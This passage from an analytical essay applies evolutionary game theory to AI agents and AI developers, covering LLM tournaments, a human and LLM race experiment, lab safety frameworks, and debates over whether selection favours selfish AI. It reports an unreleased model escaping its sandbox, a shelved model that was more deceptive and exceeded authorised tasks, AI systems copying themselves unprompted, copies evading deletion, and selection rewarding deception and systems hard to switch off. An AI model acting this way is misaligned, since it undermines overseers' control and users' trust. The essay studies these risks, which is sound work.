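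The wording of the prompt made a larger difference. When the prompt described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, Kimi's aggressive majority took over in 57% of runs without noise, up from 17%. With the same wording, the rate was 36% for Qwen, 48% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM. The results for this prompt do not fit Zúñiga Bolívar's tentative grouping of Kimi with Qwen as resistant to aggressive takeover.

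### Retaliation works less well in large groups

Retaliation protects cooperators in these tournaments because each match has only two players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users whose AI assistants followed selfish or public-spirited strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. In each generation, every user compared payoffs with another user and was more likely to copy the other's model and attitude if the other's payoff was higher.

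In the first game, players could contribute to a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. In the second, everyone benefited if at least half of the group contributed to preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvested a resource that could run out. The table shows the final share of public-spirited users and the group's total payoff, on a scale where 0% is the worst possible result and 100% the best.

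| Game | Groups of 4: public-spirited / payoff | Groups of 64: public-spirited / payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% / 65% | 11% / 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% / 57% | 9% / 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% / 91% | 19% / 15% |

A player who puts 1 into the shared fund gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not punish a particular defector without hurting everyone else. Small groups are also more likely to consist mostly of public-spirited agents by chance, and the agents in those groups do well enough for others to copy them.

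Regular partners also seem to matter, as *CoopEval* reports that cooperation based on repeated play deteriorates drastically when partners vary. Of the mechanisms it tested, contracts and mediators worked best among capable models, and the mechanisms became more effective under evolutionary pressure. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on networks, and cooperation persisted over 100 generations.

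### What a Hawk-Dove tournament would need

The Prisoner's Dilemma tests whether agents exploit cooperators and whether cooperators retaliate. It does not test brinkmanship, because a commitment to defect cannot make a rival back down. A rival that is certain to face defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it defects too, whereas in Chicken it would do better to yield.

Success in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not carry over to Chicken. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with one group of assigned personalities gained from exploiting others in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Snowdrift, a form of Chicken.

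If the payoffs for mutual defection and for cooperating with a defector were swapped, mutual defection would give both players 0 and yielding to a defector would give 1. Qwen's aggressive agents would then earn 5 per round from anyone who yielded. If the other agents yielded to them and cooperated with each other, two-thirds of the population would end up aggressive, and everyone would average 1.67 per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. If the others retaliated as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, aggressive agents would earn almost nothing and die out.

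A Hawk-Dove tournament would therefore need opponents that can choose between yielding and retaliating. If they could see a rival's disposition in some matches but not in others, comparing the two sets of matches would separate the effect of threats from that of plain aggression. Making collisions more harmful would test whether aggressive agents become rarer, as the Hawk-Dove model predicts.

The rule of reproduction would also have to change if collisions had large negative payoffs. The formula that Payne and Alloui-Cros used squares each type's relative score, so an average of −3 would produce as many offspring as an average of 3. Adding a constant to every payoff would avoid negative scores but weaken selection, because the types' scores would be proportionally closer. Removing agents that collide would represent a crash more directly. If nothing replaced them, the population could die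 out, which was impossible in these tournaments because every generation was the same size.

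## AI developers in races and in practice

Tournaments between models don't settle how the companies that build them will act. Theorists usually study developers as competitors in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team that skimps on safety is faster, but more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, and the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's progress. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, uses an evolutionary model of developers' strategies. In it, developers that ignore safety win short races, but private and public interests conflict only under some conditions, so rules that always enforce caution can do harm.

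### People in a race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the round: 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one.

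The race lasted at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only winners, including those who tied, risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

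Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60% and that a person's attitude to risk would predict their choices. They measured that attitude beforehand by offering six gambles, from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The data supported neither prediction.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
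|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the first results. People chose Unsafe more often in that condition, but the three conditions were run at different times and with different populations. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% condition and 23% in the 60% condition. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

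Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 decisions by the 338 participants. In the clearest pattern, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This figure may overstate how strongly people react from one round to the next. In the preplanned analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the association was less than half as large and not quite statistically significant.

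The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included first-round choices. After choosing Unsafe, participants with a larger lead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

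### Which strategies spread

The game's payoffs show what selection would favour if players were either always safe or always unsafe. The table gives average earnings over a whole race.

| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

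At 10%, unsafe players do better against either type and take over. At 60% and 90%, the best reply is to do what the rival does, so the result depends on the initial share of each type. Under the replicator dynamics, safe players take over at 60% only if they start as more than 68% of the population, while at 90% a starting share of 3% is enough. In Chicken, by contrast, the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve.

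Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe then fails at all three risk levels. Against a developer that always plays Safe, the unsafe opener gains half a step in the first round, plays Safe from then on, and wins. In a nine-round race where the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, it has a 10% chance of one and earns 99 on average, compared with 59 for two safe players.

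In the evolutionary model, the most common strategy is always unsafe when the risk of a setback is 10%, the unsafe opener at 60%, and the safe opener at 90%. Against an always-unsafe rival, the safe opener falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It gives up the prize but earns about 16.6 with no risk of a setback, whereas an unsafe start would earn 6.8. When the risk is high enough, the race resembles Chicken, because it is better to let a reckless rival win. This depends on the setback hitting only the winner, since staying behind would not protect anyone from a disaster that kills everyone.

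People did not behave as the model predicts under strong selection. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the model and found that it predicts 99% unsafe choices with a 10% maximum, 98% with 60% and 2% with 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the data more closely by making selection very weak and mutation more common. But at that setting, an agent that compares itself with another earning 10 points more copies it only 52.5% of the time, so much of the improved fit comes from chance.

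### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues repeated the race with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
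| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Some models responded to the risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average rate as people, but its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, was a poor predictor of the model's.

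In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe choices put a player in the lead. The human data have the same problem, since winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

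Describing the executive as the most risk-seeking type instead of the most cautious raised unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the correlation between measured risk attitude and unsafe choices was −0.015, which is practically zero. The comparison is uneven because the models were instructed to take on an attitude, while the people brought their own. Still, if a company used such models to help plan its releases, its instructions could affect their advice more than the actual risk does.

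Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model understood the game, but only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is not among the seven in the comparison.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current position | 37% |
| Updating the position after a move | 22% |
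| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

A model may therefore get the rules right but fail to track whether it is ahead, and a safe choice may not reflect a judgement about risk. In another check, Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the same game through different stories. Six of the stories changed the model's choices when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the game was identical. The seven larger models may track the race much better, but this study did not test that.

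### What developers promise if rivals are careless

Real developers also make conditional plans. Their published safety frameworks set out the safeguards a model needs before the company will release it or develop it further. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks each had a clause about less careful rivals.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it confirms what the rival did, publicly acknowledges the change, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards in a similar situation, because it would then be adding little to the total risk,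 and that it would also acknowledge that risk and urge the US government to act.

Each developer can be right that it adds little risk even when the combined risk is large. If ten developers each create an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%.

OpenAI's last condition limits how far safety standards can fall. Two developers that both follow it cannot drive each other's standards down, because neither may go below the other. A third developer without such a rule could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. Even then, their response would be milder than that of the copying strategies in the race, which answer an unsafe move with an equally unsafe one.

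Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. TIME reported that the company had dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Such a promise does not bind a company that thinks it is behind, and if several companies are nearly level, each may think it is behind.

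### Slowing down alone

OpenAI has slowed down without waiting for an agreement. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In early September, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

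Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

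These decisions are evidence against the view that competition always forces a leading developer to go as fast as it can. They are weaker evidence that a developer will accept a large loss for safety. The training pause followed an escape, and a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A developer holding back a model that customers wanted and that seemed dangerous only to other people would be more informative.

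### Proposals for shared limits

OpenAI has also asked its rivals to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described such appeals in September. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

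In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer could promise not to pass a given level until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improved, but also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

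The race experiment's payoffs show why such an agreement is attractive but fragile. With a 60% maximum risk, two safe players earn 59 each and two unsafe players earn 27.2 each, so both gain if they can agree to be safe. But one unsafe round is enough to win the prize from a rival that keeps its word, so each side must be able to detect small violations. As Constantin notes, OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

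Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan offered to work on shared measures but saw three problems with this one. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, developers can easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure perplexity after a model learns to predict text in pretraining but before reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore stay below the limit and use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable, much like a player taking an unsafe step that nobody counts.

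A limit on computing power would have its own loophole, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who for this reason considered perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power alone.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures along with the proposal and acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. A disclosure that helps rivals is more convincing than a promise that gives up nothing, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Players who copy each other can begin to cooperate in this way. But in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer that learns it is only slightly behind may be more tempted to cut corners. Disclosure is therefore safer if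 it comes together with a limit than if it comes long before one.

### What makes recklessness costly

In the experiment, a random draw determined whether the winner was punished for unsafe choices. Real developers face customers, regulators, courts and their own staff, who each punish different things.

Customers can leave when a product fails them, but they have less reason to leave over a danger that falls mostly on others. OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in the same period as the disclosures about agents escaping their sandboxes. Siddiqui attributes the freeze to heavy use of the company's Astra model, which strained its computing capacity. Demand for one plan over a few weeks is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that customers were punishing the company.

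Regulators can act before customers notice any harm. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that sees a one in three chance of a 3% fine expects to lose 1% of its turnover on average, which it may accept to release a leading model first. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which is a stronger deterrent because it takes away what the provider was racing for.

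Courts can make a company pay for harm it has caused, but not more than it owns. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of liability stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's worth. The setback in the experiment had the same limit, since a winner could lose only what it had earned in the race. Liability also has the least effect on companies already close to failure, which may be the most tempted to gamble.

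Staff often learn about a danger before outsiders do, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Siddiqui reports that resignations and warnings from former researchers preceded Altman's discussion of a pause. Constantin counts a July appeal by 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other developers among the earlier calls for shared rules. But resignations can backfire. If the most careful people leave and the company can manage without them, the remaining staff are less careful on average.

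### Firms that change and firms that lose ground

People in the race experiment changed their choices from one round to the next, and their attitudes to risk did not predict what they did. None of them went out of business. OpenAI paused training, shelved a model and released another within a few months. In both cases, behavior changed under pressure. Selection among firms is a different process, in which careless developers gain ground on careful ones even if no developer changes its behavior.

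The two can happen together, and a simple calculation separates them. Suppose that two developers are the same size, and that one spends 20% of its resources on safety and the other 10%. The industry average is 15%. A year later, the careful developer has shrunk to 40% of the industry, and both have cut their safety spending by 4 percentage points. The new average is

0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 6% = 10%.

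If neither had changed its spending, the average would have been 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%. Selection therefore accounts for 1 percentage point of the fall, and changes in conduct account for the other 4. George Price, Maynard Smith's co-author on the 1973 paper about animal conflict, devised a general equation for dividing a change into these two parts.

No comparable figures exist for real AI developers, but there are reasons to expect conduct to matter more in the short run. A company can change its release policy in a day, but it may take years to lose its place in the market. Only a few developers lead the field, so luck strongly affects which of them survive. New companies also do not always copy the most successful one. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because they wanted to emphasize safety more.

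The distinction affects which remedies would work. If developers cut corners mainly because their rivals do, a verifiable agreement could quickly reverse that behavior. If careless developers are instead displacing careful ones, rules have to stop them from profiting by carelessness, or few careful developers will be left to sign an agreement.

It also complicates the decision to quit. If the careful developer in the example closed down at the start, the industry average would fall from 15% to 10% without anyone changing their conduct. The developer can therefore argue that staying in the race makes the industry safer. But by the same measure, its presence would still raise the average if it cut its spending from 20% to 11%.

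## Which AI systems survive training, adoption and copying

A careful developer can still produce a reckless model if reckless behaviour scores well in training, and a cautious model can disappear if customers prefer another. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that pressures of this kind will favour AI systems that act against human interests, even if some developers succeed in building safe ones. The argument runs as follows:

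1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to steer it.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

Selfish behaviour here means behaviour that helps an agent's own kind to spread, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this. For example, male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals leave more offspring of their own.

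Hendrycks supports the first premise with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build different models, base new ones on old ones and copy the successes. But the conditions are broad enough that web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, also meet them, so meeting them doesn't by itself establish what kind of trait will spread.

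### Why weaker constraints might win

Hendrycks expects bad traits mainly because constraints remove options. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The two agents behave alike most of the time, but only the second can commit a crime when doing so would be profitable.

For example, a crime might be worth $1 million and carry a 10% chance of a fine. If the fine is $5 million, the second agent gains $500,000 on average. If the fine is $20 million, the crime loses money on average, so the second agent obeys the law and the two agents earn the same. Heavy fines can therefore remove the advantage of a weaker constraint. The weaker constraint becomes a disadvantage only if the agent misjudges its chances or other people avoid it because of what it might do.

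Hendrycks also expects selection to favour systems that only appear useful and systems that are hard to switch off. If a company can remove one assistant in a minute but has built its daily operations around another, the second is more likely to be running a year later.

As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with later systems. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules, whereas AlphaZero taught itself to play and large language models have acquired abilities their developers did not expect. This history shows that developers have given up some understanding in return for performance, but not that AI systems have become more aggressive.

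Selfishness and recklessness are also different traits. In Hawk-Dove, an agent that cares only about its own payoff backs down from a hawk. So even if both of Hendrycks's premises are true, they don't by themselves explain why competition would favour agents that don't back down.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on a narrower kind of selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring. But people bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and often killed those that attacked humans.

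In biology, the usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money.

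Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition between companies need not make a technology less safe. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because governments regulate it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They make a similar argument about nuclear power.

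The comparison with airlines works best for harms that fall on the customer. A plane crash harms the airline's own passengers, but a reckless AI agent may harm people who never bought or used it. Preventing those harms would depend more on regulation, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. They deny that either difficulty would make selection favour selfishness. Breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics, although they sometimes got surprising results, such as poisonous new varieties of potato.

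### Obedient to the owner, aggressive to everyone else

Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would still control their reproduction. A company may want a negotiating agent that follows its instructions and never backs down from a supplier, just as a dog owner may want a guard dog that obeys the owner and frightens everybody else.

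If every company chooses whichever type of agent earns it more, the result can be the same as under blind selection, because no company controls the overall mix of agents, even though each has foresight. In the earlier bargaining example, obstinate agents would again spread until they met each other often enough to lose their advantage, and everyone would end up worse off.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists traits that make people prone to conflict and that evolution may have favoured, including vengefulness, aggression, risk-seeking and spite towards outsiders. It suggests that competitive training could favour the same traits in AI, for instance if developers select systems by how well they do relative to other agents.

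Rewarding an agent for its lead over a rival can teach it spite. Suppose an action lowers an agent's score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. An agent trained to raise its own score learns to avoid the action, but one trained to raise its lead learns to take it, because the lead grows by 2 points. This reward would teach spite even if the rival never noticed or retreated. DiGiovanni and colleagues hypothesize that spite might emerge from reinforcement learning in a way that depends on rivals responding to it. Hammond and colleagues present the effect of relative scores as a possibility, not as something they observed in trained systems.

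### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two scenarios, much like the difference between domestic and feral animals. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody directs.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes two examples from Müller and colleagues. Tierra is a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without anybody selecting for them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are moving towards the ecosystem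 scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants.

They also disagree about whether AI will stay controllable under human selection. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, traits that don't help either one escape. Developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes and runs code can do many more things its owner did not intend.

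Another dispute concerns models with open weights, whose published parameters anybody can copy and modify. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares it to many medieval farmers breeding crops without a central plan, and argues that selectors with different tastes make it less likely that one selfish type will take over. Different tastes do protect variety, but they offer less protection where most selectors want the same thing, such as an agent that wins negotiations.

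Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as described in Ao and Wu's *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), models AI inside machines that copy themselves. In the model, an AI that promotes its own copying can spread at the expense of efficient production, especially if people cannot fully see how it works.

Suppose one type of machine devotes most of its effort to useful work and grows in number by 2% per period. Another does less useful work per machine but grows by 5%. After 100 periods, the ratio of the second type to the first has risen about 18-fold. The second type spreads without threatening or fighting anyone, so even uncontrolled copying need not select for aggression.

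### Containing systems that copy themselves

Müller and colleagues warn that trying to remove such systems could make them harder to remove, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If 100 of a program's million copies can evade deletion, a sweep that deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies leaves about 1,000 of them, along with the 100 evaders. The evaders' share rises from 0.01% to 9%. After a second sweep, nearly all the remaining copies are evaders.

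Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eliminate but expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one over computer viruses. Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This point is weaker than it looks, because a parasite that did wipe out its host would probably have disappeared with it. The surviving cases therefore give too favourable a picture, as they do with disasters that kill a whole population.

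Boudry's practical disagreement with Müller and colleagues is fairly narrow. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want humans to have absolute and complete central control over AI reproduction. Boudry doubts that the danger is close, but in *What Does AI Want?*, published in July 2026, he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

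In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could allow an ecosystem to begin. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, since a model that cannot evolve alone might evolve as part of a larger system that stores, changes and copies agents.

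### An AI that cannot defect

Most AI systems spread because people choose to use them, not because they copy themselves. Hendrycks expects users to prefer the less constrained system. Ao and Wu show that users, like Schelling's house buyer, may instead choose a constraint because it changes what the other side does.

In their model, people meet in random pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are the same as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each person first chooses an AI to act for them. One AI can only cooperate, while the other leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. The players see each other's choice of AI before they act.

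Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, so they value it at 6, more than the 5 they would get by defecting. Nobody can see another person's type.

Without AI, a conditional cooperator gains 1 by cooperating with someone who also cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating with a defector, so cooperation is worthwhile only if conditional cooperators make up at least half of the population. Below that share, everyone defects and earns 1.

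The constrained AI makes cooperation possible at a much lower share. When a conditional cooperator is the first to adopt it, other conditional cooperators can see that this person will cooperate, so they cooperate too. The adopter then values the result at 6 instead of 1, a gain of 5. Selfish people defect anyway, which costs the adopter 1. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, adoption pays when

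5x > 1 − x, which gives x > 1/6, or about 17%.

Not all conditional cooperators adopt the constrained AI, because one adopter in a pair is enough for both to cooperate. The table shows the outcomes for different shares below 50%, calculated with Ao and Wu's formulas.

| Conditional cooperators | Of these, share using the constrained AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish people's material payoff |
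|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 17% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, both they and selfish people earn more on average than the 1 they would get without AI, but selfish people gain more. Selfish people get 5 when they meet a user of the constrained AI (28% of the population) and 1 when they meet anyone else. Users of the constrained AI get 3 when they meet a conditional cooperator and nothing otherwise, so they average 1.2, the least of any group. They still choose this AI because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake, and the material payoffs don't include that satisfaction.

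Selfish preferences therefore spread. As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer people want the constrained AI. When conditional cooperators fall to 17% of the population, nobody uses it, everyone defects, and the cooperation it brought ends. Without AI, a population that started with 40% conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, since both types would have earned a payoff of 1.

This matches Hendrycks's conclusion that the constrained system eventually loses, but for a different reason. The constraint attracts users at first, then fails because it changes which kinds of people do well. Ao and Wu assume that preferences change slowly compared with behaviour, so the period of cooperation could be long. It might be much shorter if the preferences belong to companies that can go out of business.

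The result also depends on the AI having to cooperate even with somebody who is free to defect. Ao and Wu mention earlier work by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) on programs that can read each other's code. Such a program can cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return, which gives selfish people nobody to exploit.

### Hidden constraints, leaks and refusals

A constraint that opponents can't see doesn't encourage them to cooperate, but hiding it also limits the exploitation. If each player sees the other's AI only half of the time, conditional cooperators stop adopting the constrained AI once their share falls to 33%. Selection against them stops there too, so about twice as many conditional cooperators remain as when the AI is always visible. With these payoffs, Ao and Wu's result covers cases where players see the other's AI more than a third of the time.

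A leak has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI fails to enforce cooperation 10% of the time, leaving the user free to choose, and the opponent cannot tell when this happens. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with the AI because it usually cooperates, but the user sometimes avoids cooperating alone. This makes the AI slightly more attractive, so people keep using it for longer than they would with a perfect constraint. Selection against conditional cooperators therefore continues until their share falls to 15.5%. The result holds only for small leaks, below one in three with these payoffs.

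Ao and Wu then let either player refuse to interact after seeing the other's AI. If a refusal gives each player 0.5, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not. Selfish people adopt it too, because they earn 3 by doing so and only 0.5 if others refuse them. Both types then earn the same, so selection no longer favours either.

But a right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. If only 10% of people are conditional cooperators, they may all use the constrained AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people deal with each other and earn 1. Conditional cooperators then average 0.75 and selfish people 0.95. Selection against conditional cooperators continues even though nobody exploits them, because they give up deals that would have earned them 1. With these numbers, this can happen when conditional cooperators make up between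 about 8% and 17% of people. At those shares, nobody would have used the constrained AI without the right to refuse.

Refusal works well when people without the constrained AI would have few partners left. A marketplace that admitted only constrained agents could create that situation from the start, but someone would have to verify the constraints.

### Selecting on what people can see

Developers and users can select only on what they notice. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues argue that tests of complex AI will inevitably examine outward behaviour, and so can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a million uses would produce about 100 failures. Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits. But an AI model with a rare, undetected defect can be copied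 a million times, which a breeder could not do with a dog.

Selection can also favour behaviour that misleads the people doing the selecting. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. A system's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. For example, a system that receives three times its share of computing power now, but whose descendants never grow, ends up at 3, while one that starts at 1 and whose descendants double in each of nine generations reaches 512.

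Harris then lets the score that people assign depend on both usefulness and deception. Selection increases both, even though people control which systems reproduce. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement, so that systems would gain less by flattering or misleading a judge. This would not necessarily discourage recklessness. An agent that ignores the danger to others may finish more tasks and score higher, unless the score also counts the harm.

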